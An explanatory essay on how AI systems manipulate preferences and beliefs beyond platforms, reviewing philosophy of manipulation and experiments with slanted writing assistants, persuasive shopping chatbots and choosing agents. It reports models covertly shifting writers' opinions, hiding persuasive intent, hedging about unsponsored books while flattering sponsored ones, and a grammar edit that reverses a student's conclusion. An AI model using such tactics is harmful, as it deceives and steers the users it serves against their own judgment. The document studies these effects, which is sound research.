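# How AI systems shape preferences and exploit psychological vulnerabilities beyond online platforms

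## Manipulation, preferences and psychological traits: the terms and the question

AI systems influence what people believe, want and do in many parts of life. They rank posts on social media, finish sentences in word processors, recommend products, answer questions about money and health, and keep lonely people company. Researchers who study AI manipulation try to determine when such influence stops being ordinary persuasion, how strong it is, and how lawmakers should respond.

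A social media feed is the familiar case. Sunstein's *Manipulation* recounts how Facebook's data science team altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week in 2012. The team showed some users fewer posts with positive words and others fewer with negative words, then checked whether the emotions users expressed online changed too. Other people had written the posts, and Facebook's software only chose which ones to show. By contrast, when someone drafting a letter to their landlord pauses, a writing tool can suggest a next sentence that no other user wrote. The writer accepts or rejects it, and nobody else will read it unless the writer sends the letter.

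Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform is, roughly, a service that stores content supplied by its users and spreads it to the public. A social network does both, so it is a platform. A writing tool usually isn't, because it produces text for one person and returns it to them, although a social network can build such a tool into its own service. This legal distinction doesn't show which of the two has more effect on the person using it.

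Where a rule on manipulation should apply and what it should protect are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse. The rule could apply only on platforms, or wherever an AI system talks to people. It could protect behaviour alone, or also preferences and psychological traits, as Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023) propose in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*.

### What influence can change

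*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses "persuasion" for any influence aimed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. It treats manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion, in which the influencer gets around the other person's capacity to reason. Rational persuasion instead offers facts and reasons that the person can check and reject.

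Suppose a city plans to close its centre to cars, and a resident asks a chatbot about the plan. A belief is something the resident takes to be true, such as that the closure would clean the air. An attitude is the position they report on the issue, usually as a number, such as 70 out of 100 in favour. A preference is a liking or disliking that guides choice, such as liking the tram better than driving. Franklin and colleagues count automatic and unconscious likings as preferences, as well as considered ones. Behaviour is what the resident does, such as signing a petition or selling the car. These often don't change together. For example, people may sign a petition to get out of an awkward conversation without changing their beliefs.

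### Three accounts of manipulation, and a guilt trip

Philosophers mostly agree that manipulation is neither rational argument nor coercion, but they agree on little else about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) tests the rival accounts against everyday tactics such as nagging, peer pressure and gaslighting. Guilt trips are an especially useful test case because the target can usually see what is going on.

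Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York City, and her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her how frightened her parents will be, because he knows this will make her feel extremely guilty. He also thinks she ought to feel guilty. Janice cancels the trip.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that the target isn't aware of and could not easily notice. Their definition covers many common worries about software, such as that the wording or order of options can steer a choice without anyone noticing. It also separates manipulation from argument and threats, which both work in the open. But Mike hides nothing, and Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum accept that an open guilt trip like his is not manipulation. On their view,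 if Janice knows what Mike is doing and can resist, she has simply let a bad reason move her, and if she can't resist, he has coerced her.

Klenk thinks this is the wrong answer, and not only because of the example. If manipulation must be hidden, a car salesman isn't manipulating a customer who sees through his flattery, so whether he manipulates depends on how alert the customer is. A customer who could have noticed but didn't then seems partly at fault. Governments might also conclude that they should train the public to spot tricks and leave the people who use them alone. A defender could require only *attempted* concealment, which deals with the alert customer but still doesn't cover Mike. Other philosophers require only that the manipulator hide their intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a teenager who nags for a new phone and whose intentions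 are obvious.

Whether manipulation has to be hidden matters for AI systems because disclosure is a common remedy. If it does, a shopping assistant that discloses its commission and explains how the commission shapes its advice is no longer manipulating. Otherwise, the disclosure may change very little.

Klenk's own proposal is that manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method of getting them there without caring whether it reveals to them any reasons they have for doing, thinking or feeling it. Because the carelessness concerns the method, a salesman may sincerely believe that the customer needs the car and still manipulate, if he would have used the same flattery whether or not it showed the customer why they needed it.

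Klenk counts the guilt trip as manipulation on this definition. That seems right if Mike chose his words for the guilt they would cause. It is less obvious if he meant them partly as information, since he did tell Janice about her parents' fear, which is arguably a reason for her to reconsider. The definition is also wide enough to include parents who coax small children and officials who arrange options so that people drift toward the better one. This breadth is not a problem for Klenk, because the account treats "manipulation" as a morally neutral word and leaves the question of wrongness for later. The definition fits software well. A company that tunes a sales assistant to raise revenue will keep whatever wording raises revenue, whether or not it tells the customer anything useful, and nobody at the company needs to intend a deception.

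The third account begins with the state of the target's mind. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) describes belief, desire and emotion as three levers, each with an ideal setting. A belief should be true and relevant to the matter at hand, a desire should follow what the person thinks they have most reason to do, and an emotion should suit the situation. Someone acts manipulatively when they try to move one of these levers away from its ideal. The paper's closest example to a guilt trip is a sulk by Hansel, who takes turns with Gretel choosing where to eat. When it is Gretel's turn, Hansel sulks so that she will give his wishes more weight than they deserve. She already knows what he wants, so he hasn't deceived her.

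By the same reasoning, a guilt trip manipulates by producing more guilt than the situation warrants. In the 1996 account, the manipulator's own beliefs determine how much guilt is warranted. Mike sincerely believes that Janice should feel terrible, so he isn't manipulating her. Other philosophers, including Jason Hanna, use an objective standard, under which Mike manipulates Janice if her guilt is excessive. Someone would then have to decide how guilty Janice should feel about a holiday, and few regulators would want to make that judgment.

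Plain pressure is also a problem for this account, because a person who gives in to nagging may have no false belief or misplaced emotion. In a 2025 revision described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle treats giving in as a separate kind of mistake, in which the target acts against their better judgment. That would cover Janice's case if she still thinks she should go and cancels only to make the feeling stop. It remains an open question whether all manipulative pressure works this way.

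Some writers have given up on an exact definition of manipulation. Barnhill suggests asking which feature of an influence prompted the complaint and whether that feature is a problem. Sunstein argues that the law can manage with an approximate definition. A workable one is influence that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning, often, but not necessarily, without their noticing.

### Preferences that choices can change

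People can state a preference or reveal it through their choices, and AI developers use both kinds. As Franklin and colleagues explain, recommender systems learn from what users choose, while training on human feedback uses what people say they like.

Neither is a perfect guide to what is good for someone. The economics paper *How are preferences revealed* contrasts revealed preferences with a person's actual interests and lists five conditions that make a gap between the two more likely: passive choice (such as accepting a default), complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices that trade the present against the future. A person who asks an assistant to pick a loan and accepts the first suggestion could easily meet all five.

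A further complication is that choosing something can change how much a person likes it. Ariely and Norton (2008) review the evidence in *How actions create--not just reveal--preferences*. In a classic experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid people a small or a large sum to do a boring task and then tell someone else that it was enjoyable. Those who received the small sum ended up liking the task more, apparently because the money was too little to explain the lie, and they were more willing to come back for a similar experiment. In another study, participants said whether they would buy various products at a price set by the last two digits of their social security number, and then bid on them. People with higher numbers bid more for wine, and their later bids stayed consistent with that arbitrary starting point, higher for better bottles and lower for worse ones. In what Ariely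 and Norton call "self-herding", people look at what they did before, infer that they must have liked it, and keep doing it. They leave open whether the wine actually becomes more enjoyable or whether people only misjudge how much they enjoy it.

The most common experiment on whether choosing changes preferences has a flaw. As *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* describes it, participants rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating typically goes up and the rejected one's goes down. Chen and Risen objected that this can happen even when nobody's preferences have changed. Suppose someone rates two posters 6 out of 10 but slightly prefers the first. They will tend to choose it, and the same slight preference may lead them to rate the posters 7 and 5 the second time.

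*When Flexibility Is Stable* sets out the replies to this objection. One is that it loses force the more random people's choices are, and choices between nearly equal options may be quite random. The better reply comes from an experiment in which Sharot and colleagues had participants rate holiday destinations and then make a "blind" choice, which felt like choosing but could not have been guided by their existing preferences. Ratings still shifted afterwards, but not when a computer made the decision. Chen and Risen themselves accept blind choice as a valid test. So the effect looks real, though the older studies probably overstate it.

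With AI systems, this could create a loop. Franklin and colleagues argue that when a system learns a user's preferences, it changes what it shows, which changes what the user does and, in turn, what the user prefers. A nudge toward one purchase could then influence the user long after the purchase. The experiments on posters and holidays make this plausible, but they don't show that it happens with any particular product.

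### Psychological traits

A psychological trait is a fairly stable characteristic that differs between people and that researchers can measure. The best-known model of personality, the Big Five, has five of them:

- openness to experience (curious at one end, cautious at the other)
- conscientiousness (organised or careless)
- extraversion (outgoing or reserved)
- agreeableness (compassionate or critical)
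- neuroticism (nervous or resilient)

A rival model, HEXACO, adds a sixth factor, honesty-humility. Personality is only a small part of what psychologists measure. Franklin and colleagues also point to suggestibility, hypnotisability and "nudgeability" (how much the arrangement of options sways a person's decisions), though they concede that these three are less stable than the Big Five.

A trait makes a person vulnerable only in some situations. An insurance chatbot, for example, can more easily exploit a nervous person if it opens with the worst that could happen. Many vulnerabilities come not from traits but from circumstances such as debt, grief or a bad night's sleep, which can make almost anyone easier to pressure.

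### Two meanings of "beyond platforms"

Influence "beyond platforms" can mean influence through other products, such as writing tools, shopping assistants, companion apps or toys. It can also mean influence that starts on a platform and carries over into life off it, as when a feed leaves someone gloomy at dinner or changes how they vote. Facebook's 2012 experiment is evidence of neither, because the company altered users' feeds and measured only what they then posted on Facebook.

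The two meanings require different evidence and different laws. A researcher can study the writing tool by running an experiment inside it, but studying carry-over requires following people after they log off. A rule for platforms can in principle deal with carry-over, because the platform is still the source, but it does not cover a toy.

### Four measures of strength

Akbulut and colleagues separate the harm in the process of manipulation, which disrespects a person's reasoning even if it fails, from the harm in its outcome. Experiments mostly measure outcomes, and those differ a lot in how much they show. In rising order of strength:

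1. **An immediate choice.** The participant picks the product or sentence that the system favoured. The position of an option on a screen can be enough for this, and nothing else about the person need have changed.
2. **A reported attitude.** The participant gives a different number on a scale after the encounter. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, asked for a rating from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with a chatbot.
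3. **A choice kept after the influence is revealed.** The researcher explains what the system was doing, offers a chance to switch, and the participant stays put.
4. **A change that lasts for weeks.** The researcher comes back later and finds the new attitude, preference or habit still there.

The order reflects how deeply an influence affects a person, not how trustworthy the data are. A choice with real money behind it can be better evidence than a reported attitude, because people can pick any number on a scale without consequence. Akbulut and colleagues added tasks involving commitments and money for a similar reason.

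The third measure needs the most care. Someone may keep a product after learning about the sales pitch because it suits them, or because having chosen it has made them like it more. If people in a comparison group who never encountered the system rarely pick that product, the first explanation is less plausible. The fourth measure depends on participants coming back, and those who do may not be typical of those who started.

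## Writing assistants that favour one opinion

Autocomplete is well suited to testing influence outside platforms because researchers can change its suggestions without changing the rest of the writing task. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to answer a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant, built on OpenAI's early language model GPT-3, that suggested continuations whenever they paused. The researchers used hidden prompts to instruct the model to explain why social media is good for society or, for about half of the assisted writers, why it is bad. Writers could accept a suggestion word by word with the tab key, ask for another, or keep typing.

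Independent judges then labelled the posts sentence by sentence. Writers whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that it is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. The posts alone don't show that opinions changed, because people earning $1.50 for a short task may have let the tool do some of the writing. The researchers also asked participants afterwards for their own opinions. Of the unaided writers, 35% said that social media is good for society, against 45% of those with the favourable assistant. The favourable assistant moved opinions by 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread) and the critical one by 0.19, compared with an effect of about 0.5 on the posts.

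Few writers noticed the slant. Of those who already agreed with it, 10% said the suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed.

The study covered only one topic, on which many people have mixed feelings. Jakesch and colleagues asked people about their initial opinions only at the end, and the assistant had slightly influenced those answers too.

### More issues, and a list to read instead

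Four of the same researchers worked on a larger follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026). It reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in total.

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the three conditions. One group wrote alone. Another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all favouring standardised tests. The third had no autocomplete but read a list of the AI-generated arguments before writing. Participants then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones, so that they wouldn't guess its purpose.

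The answers ran from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), with 3 for "not sure". People who wrote with the slanted assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone, which is almost half the distance from "not sure" to a mild yes. This is an average, so it could also reflect a few people moving a long way. The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the autocomplete.

The second experiment used GPT-4 and gave each of 1,097 people one of four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The tool's suggestions were slanted liberal on some topics and conservative on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view," and the tool continued with a sentence saying that the death penalty violates the Eighth Amendment. This time the researchers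 had recorded everyone's opinion weeks earlier. Compared with those earlier opinions, the assisted writers' views shifted towards the tool's slant, while the control group's didn't shift.

In the first experiment, roughly 30% of assisted writers accepted no suggested words, but their opinions still ended up closer to the assistant's position than the control group's did. This comparison calls for caution because nobody assigned people at random to refuse suggestions. However, Jakesch and colleagues had found that people accept fewer suggestions when they disagree with them, so the refusers probably included disproportionately many people who disagreed with the assistant. That should have put them further from its position than the control group, which makes the opposite result harder to dismiss.

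### Why warnings may have failed

About three-quarters of assisted writers called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the tool had affected their thinking. In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it straight afterwards. Neither changed the size of the shift. "Nothing helped," says Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. The team had expected the warnings to work because similar ones help against misinformation.

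The experiments weren't designed to explain this, but the denials suggest one reason. People who are sure that a biased tool didn't affect them see nothing to correct, even after learning of the bias. A general warning also gives writers no way to tell which ideas they would have had anyway. The debriefing resembles the third measure of strength, a choice kept after the influence is revealed, but what it can show is limited because participants may have kept their new opinions in the belief that they had always held them.

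A separate study of political writing found much the same. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 669 people edit AI-written paragraphs until the text reflected their own views. Some first had to click through a notice, for example that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. They edited no more often than people who saw no notice, and they were just as likely to prefer the AI's paragraph to their own. ("Sponsored" labels on the products that a shopping assistant promotes do little better.)

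In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues showed Indian and American writers a bar chart of the AI's supposed values on matters such as trust and religion. The share of the final essay that came from the AI fell by about 20% on average. The study had only 149 participants, and it measured how much AI text they used, not what they came to believe. Using less of the text may not protect writers' opinions, because people in the Williams-Ceci experiment changed their views even when they accepted no suggestions.

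Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning has to appear next to the suggestion while the person is writing. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes a similar interface, which shows writers how closely their draft follows the AI's text as they type. People who tried it while thinking aloud used it to decide when to paraphrase and how much they wanted the AI to shape their text. It is not yet known whether it would stop their opinions from shifting.

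Opinions moved about as far with a warning as without one, which is a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum could reply that the warning revealed the slant but not its effect on the writer, which seems fair. But a regulator relying on disclosure would then have to disclose the effect too, and it is hard to see how a label could do that for an individual writer.

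### How suggestions get into a writer's thinking

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation for why even writers who refuse the assistant's suggestions shift their opinions. They interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a slanted assistant, playing back each session and asking what the writer had been thinking at each point. They also reanalysed the logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment.

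People normally start writing by searching their memory for something to say. In these sessions, a suggestion appeared within a second or two of a pause, so writers read it instead of continuing to search. One interviewee, a trained writer, began typing fast enough to prevent suggestions from appearing. The others mostly asked themselves whether they agreed with the suggested sentence, which is easier than thinking of one, and their standard for agreeing was low. Someone who had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media accepted suggestions about fake news and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Writers then added their own examples and wording but usually kept the underlying idea. Even those who objected often wrote a rebuttal, so they still wrote about the topic the tool had raised.

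Bhat and colleagues call this "reactive writing". The interviewees felt in control because they could reject or edit anything. They did control the sentences, but they had no say in which ideas the assistant suggested.

The logs fit this description. Assisted writers took about 31% of their text from the tool but finished only about 7.5% sooner, presumably because they spent much of the saved time judging suggestions. When a writer saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as addiction or loneliness, the odds that the topic appeared in the essay were about four times as high. In the text that people wrote themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high.

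Only some of these figures support a causal claim. Jakesch and colleagues assigned the assistants at random, so the slant caused the differences between the groups in topics, arguments and reported opinions. The odds are weaker evidence of causation, because autocomplete continues what the writer has already written. Someone who begins a sentence about addiction will tend to get suggestions about addiction, and would have covered the topic anyway. Bhat and colleagues also didn't test whether the people whose topics changed most were the ones whose opinions changed most. They describe the work as "not strictly causal" and propose that later experiments test the link to persuasion.

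Williams-Ceci mentions three ways that writing something might change what a person thinks. People may adjust their opinion to match what they have written, as Festinger and Carlsmith's participants apparently did after praising a boring task. They may read their own essay and infer that they must believe it, which resembles Ariely and Norton's self-herding. Or the slanted arguments may be the ones that come to mind when they answer the survey, an effect psychologists call biased scanning.

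The last of these explanations best fits reactive writing and the participants who refused suggestions, since they had no borrowed sentences to justify, though they may have written slanted ones of their own. New information probably isn't the whole explanation, because the list of arguments had less effect than the autocomplete. Posts in the 2023 study also leaned towards the slant from the first sentence, whereas a writer who was being gradually persuaded should have drifted towards it. However, repetition and timing could account for some of the gap between the list and the autocomplete, because the list's readers saw the arguments once, before they began writing, while autocomplete users kept seeing them mid-sentence.

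### Whether the shift lasts

Both autocomplete studies measured opinions straight after the writing task, and Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift in theirs was "likely transient". The closest evidence on persistence comes from chatbots. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either presented it favourably or gave a balanced account. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, close to the 2023 result on the same subject, and three weeks later the difference was still 0.101. Some of the autocomplete effect may well last for weeks too, but co-writing an essay differs from having a conversation, so this would need to be tested.

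The main experiment by Velez and colleagues is less worrying. For eight weeks, a chatbot covertly added arguments about universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever they fitted the conversation. Attitudes moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, with no clear sign that the effect grew over time. One openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point on a five-point scale. The slanted autocomplete shifted attitudes to standardised testing by roughly the same amount, although the questions differed. In both cases the researchers chose the topic. People with the covert chatbot chose their own topics, and 40% of them never came across a mention of basic income.

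A writing assistant probably has the same limitation, since it can slant an essay on the death penalty only if someone is writing one. Most people rarely write such essays, though students, journalists and campaign staff might encounter slanted suggestions every week. Naaman points out in Science News that swaying 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election. In a state with millions of voters, a very small average effect would sway that many. Velez and colleagues converted their eight-week result into votes on a hypothetical ballot and estimated a shift of about one percentage point, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero.

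### Slant in ordinary tools

The researchers built a strong slant into their assistants on purpose. In the 2023 study, judges found that 86% of the full sentences the model suggested supported the intended side. Commercial tools are unlikely to be so one-sided on most topics, and people writing for their own reasons may take more care than paid members of an online panel.

However, ordinary models do change what people's writing says. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic revise 86 student essays on self-driving cars from 2021. All three pushed the essays in a similar direction, even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had concluded that America might not be ready for self-driving cars, because the perks did not outweigh the cons. Anthropic's Claude Haiku reversed this comparison in its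 grammar edit, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. Those who relied heavily on a chatbot were much more likely to end up neutral. But they had chosen to rely on it, and people without a firm view may be the most likely to do so.

Röttger and colleagues found what looks like the opposite effect. They gave Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT a person's position on a political issue, as a rating, a few bullet points or a full draft, and asked for a paragraph. Readers who didn't know about the AI rated the writer as more extreme (by 4.5 points out of 100) and more confident (by 7.8) when they read the AI's paragraph than when they read the person's own. The two findings may be compatible, since models often take no side when the prompt doesn't give one but overstate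 the writer's position when it does.

Neither study measured whether the writers' opinions shifted toward the text. There is some reason to suspect that they could, because writers preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 63% of cases, and about half the time they said it reflected their opinion better. Röttger and colleagues also tried to fix the exaggeration. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position didn't help. Generating several paragraphs and picking the one closest to the writer's stance cut the exaggeration by more than half, but writers then preferred the AI's version in only 49% of cases, down from 59%, so companies that sell writing tools have little reason to do it.

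## Shopping assistants that promote sponsored products

Shopping studies can record which product a person chooses, which is firmer evidence than a rating on a five-point scale. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose a book to keep. The catalogue held 5,495 Kindle titles from Goodreads lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s, at an average price of $7.40. The software secretly selected one in five of the displayed books at random to be sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore no better or worse than the rest, and shoppers who ignored the promotion would have chosen one about 20% of the time.

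Each person used one of five versions of the shop. The first was an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books at the top. The other four used a chatbot, which showed its recommendations in a row that people could swipe through. The chatbot ran on one of five leading models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, or one of two Chinese models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b. In the mildest chat version, the sponsored book came first but the chatbot described every book neutrally. In the other three, the researchers instructed the model to persuade people to pick the sponsored book. One of these also warned shoppers and labeled the promoted books "Sponsored", and in another the researchers told the model to hide its intent.

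Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether the shop had favoured any books and, if so, which ones. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they reported no bias.

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Per 100 shoppers, compared with chance (20) | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2 more | 2.9% |
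| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 7 more | 3.6% |
| Chat that persuades | 61.2% | 41 more | 17.9% |
| Chat that persuades, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 36 more | 35.1% |
| Chat that persuades and hides its intent | 40.7% | 21 more | 9.5% |

People using the search page did not choose sponsored books clearly more often than chance would predict. Those using the neutral chatbot chose them slightly more often than search page users did, but the difference could be noise. So the chat format and placing a book first each had little effect. But the share of people who chose a sponsored book more than doubled when the chatbot was instructed to persuade them. The five models were about equally persuasive.

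*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test by Wu and colleagues in which a soft nudge from the operator was enough to make most of 23 leading models recommend a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price.

People may be harder to steer when they are spending their own money, which nobody in the e-book shop was. On the other hand, a real advertiser wouldn't promote books at random. It would try to match them to the shopper's interests, which could make the pitch more effective. (Whether matching a pitch to someone's personality helps is a separate dispute.)

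### Who noticed, and what the labels did

Only 22.3% of people who used the persuasive chatbot reported any bias, and 14.6% did when it hid its intent. At least 39 of every 100 shoppers took a sponsored book without reporting bias, even if everyone who reported bias also took one. When the chatbot hid its intent, the minimum was 26 of every 100.

Concealment seems a poor strategy for a seller. For every 100 shoppers, it kept about 8 from noticing the promotion but led to about 20 fewer choices of sponsored products. A company that feared a scandal might accept that tradeoff, but one that cared only about sales would have little reason to hide the pitch, because most people didn't notice the undisguised one either. This complicates the suggestion that manipulation requires *attempted* concealment, since that definition applies much less clearly to the chatbot with the undisguised pitch, which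 was more effective, than to the one that hid its intent.

The labels and the warning matter more in practice, because advertising law relies heavily on disclosure. Together they lowered the share of shoppers choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which Salvi and colleagues could not distinguish from chance. They had designed the study to detect differences of about 10 points, so disclosure may still protect five or six shoppers in every 100. The comparison also isn't strictly randomised, because the researchers ran the labelled version in a second experiment, two weeks after the first ended. Even so, the labels don't look like adequate protection, since more than half of the people who saw them still chose a sponsored book.

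Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the label without connecting it to the chatbot's messages. Some may not have minded. A shopper who sees that a book is sponsored, likes the sound of it and chooses it hasn't been deceived about the sponsorship and, when surveyed, may not describe what happened as bias. The models also occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

A label also appears only on the sponsored book. Much of the sales pitch was in what the chatbot said about the others.

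### How the models sold the books

Salvi and colleagues identified six techniques the models used to make a book sound more appealing and five they used to make one sound less appealing. They then had three language models check every description for these techniques, and counted a technique only when all three found it.

When instructed to persuade, the chatbots used superlatives or emotional language for nearly every sponsored book and hardly ever for the rest, whereas without that instruction they described both in much the same style. They were also much more likely to connect the sponsored book to the shopper's tastes (a gap of 65 percentage points) and to make flattering claims that nobody could check against the catalogue (43 points). Outright falsehoods were rare, at about 3 points.

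The chatbot's descriptions of the other books were 55 points more likely to contain caveats or warnings, and 42 points more likely to be so flat that they gave no reason to be interested. On average, it wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. Someone who asks for a thriller might read a paragraph on why the sponsored book is perfect for a fan of unreliable narrators, and then read that another is "a detective novel, though some find it slow".

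Making the alternatives sound worse was also the tactic most strongly associated with shoppers choosing the sponsored book. Other things being equal, shoppers were about 21 percentage points more likely to choose it if the model hedged about every other book and never about the sponsored one than if it treated them all alike. The difference was 19 points for flat descriptions of the alternatives and 12 for personalisation. Superlatives were not associated with shoppers' choices, probably because the models used them for almost every sponsored book, leaving too few conversations without them for comparison.

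These figures are associations, and they may overstate what the techniques achieved. The researchers randomly assigned the instruction to persuade, but the model selected the techniques during each conversation. For example, a shopper might write that the sponsored thriller sounds ideal and ask whether the others are worth a look. The model might then reply with caveats about the others, and the shopper would take the thriller, as they were already going to do.

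The version that hid its intent gives some support to the causal explanation. In that version, the models used fewer flat descriptions (down from 42 points to 8) and less personalisation (down from 65 to 33), and they also won over fewer shoppers. The researchers estimate that the changes in technique account for 57% of that loss, but the estimate relies on the same associations and so has the same weakness. To settle whether the techniques cause the effect, researchers would have to tell the model which technique to use, one at a time.

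If underdescribing the alternatives does matter, one remedy is to make the assistant describe every product in the same way. *Just Ask for a Table* reports that users can defeat sponsored recommendations in twelve models by asking for a table, in a request of thirty tokens (perhaps twenty words). This may help because a table has the same columns for every product. However, shoppers have to think of asking for one, and most people in the e-book shop saw nothing wrong.

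### Whether people came to want the books

To test how much shoppers wanted the books they had chosen, Salvi and colleagues let everyone keep their book or exchange it for $1. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept it, with no clear difference between the versions of the shop. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored, and offered the same exchange again. The share keeping their book fell by 1.2 percentage points among people who had used the search page, by 3.2 points among those who had used the neutral chatbot, and by about 5 points for each of the three persuasive chatbots.

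Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots produced real conviction. If people had only gone along with the chatbots, they should have given up their books more readily than everyone else, and they didn't. Most of those who kept a book still kept it after learning about the persuasion, which is close to the third of the four measures of strength. This argument has some merit. Because sponsorship was random, the chatbots must have drawn many people away from books they would otherwise have chosen, yet these people valued the replacements about as much as other people valued their books.

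But offering people $1 for a cheap book is a weak test of whether the sales pitch changed what they liked. In every version of the shop, more than 60% of people preferred the dollar, and in a pilot nearly everyone took the cash when the offer was $2. Most participants evidently didn't care much about their book, however they had chosen it. The similar rates may only show that one well-liked novel is about as good as another to someone doing an 11-minute task for $2. A much better test would have been to let people swap their book for the one they might have chosen without the pitch, but they were only offered cash.

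The 5-point drop after the debriefing is also larger than it sounds, since it amounts to about one in seven of the roughly 35% of people who were keeping their book. Some of those who changed their minds may have wanted the book less once they knew why the chatbot had praised it, and others may just have been annoyed.

The survey answers support the more sceptical reading. Chatbot users were more satisfied with the experience than search page users, but they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it in the next month. The experiment therefore provides strong evidence that a chatbot can change what people pick, but little evidence about whether it changes their preferences. The researchers did not follow up weeks later to see who had read their book. Doing so would have been hard because a logistical problem, discovered only after the data were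 collected, forced them to pay people the price of the book instead of sending it.

### Agents that choose for people

Some AI agents choose for people rather than persuade them, for instance by ordering groceries or booking a restaurant. These agents can change what people get even when no advertiser is involved. *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) compared such agents' choices with people's own in two studies.

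The first study used old data from 1,000 American Facebook users. OpenAI's GPT-4o repeatedly chose between two pages that a user already followed. A generic agent had no information about the user, while a personalised one had a profile based on their posts and likes. Compared with picking at random from each pair, both agents chose the more popular page more often, which made the resulting set of choices less distinctive. The shift was small, at 0.21 standard deviations for the generic agent and 0.08 for the personalised one.

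In the second study, 348 people each picked 10 to 15 films, books and podcasts from lists of 150, and agents running on GPT-5-mini picked the same number for them. The generic agent's choices were more than two standard deviations less distinctive than people's own. The personalised agent, which had a summary of the person's ChatGPT history, made choices that were 0.74 standard deviations more distinctive than the person's own, although the items it picked for each person were somewhat more alike than the ones the person had picked. The claim that agents flatten people's tastes is therefore well supported for an agent that has no information about its user, but for a personalised agent it depends on the study and the measure.

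Matz and colleagues also changed the order in which people saw the items when choosing for themselves. Even an order personalised by ChatGPT made almost no difference to how distinctive or varied their choices were, which is consistent with the weak effect of placement in the e-book shop.

None of this shows that anyone's preferences changed, because the researchers recorded what the agents picked, not how people felt about the picks afterwards. The experiment on holiday destinations gives some reason to doubt that delegating a choice affects people in the same way as making it, since their ratings didn't shift when a computer chose for them. If that carries over to shopping, an assistant that persuades someone to pick a book could affect their later tastes more than an agent that orders one for them. But a person whose agent always orders popular novels may still get used to them.

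### Advertising in chatbots now

The advertising that companies say they run in chatbots is much tamer than the persuasive e-book shop. OpenAI, which has gone furthest, began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. By late October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the rules of the original test. Ads went only to adults on the free plan and the cheap Go plan. They carried a label, sat apart from the answer, and did "not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". OpenAI matched them to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and how the user had reacted to earlier ads. Advertisers received totals, such as the number of clicks, but not users' chats. Users could turn off personalisation, and those on the free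 plan could turn off ads entirely in exchange for fewer daily messages.

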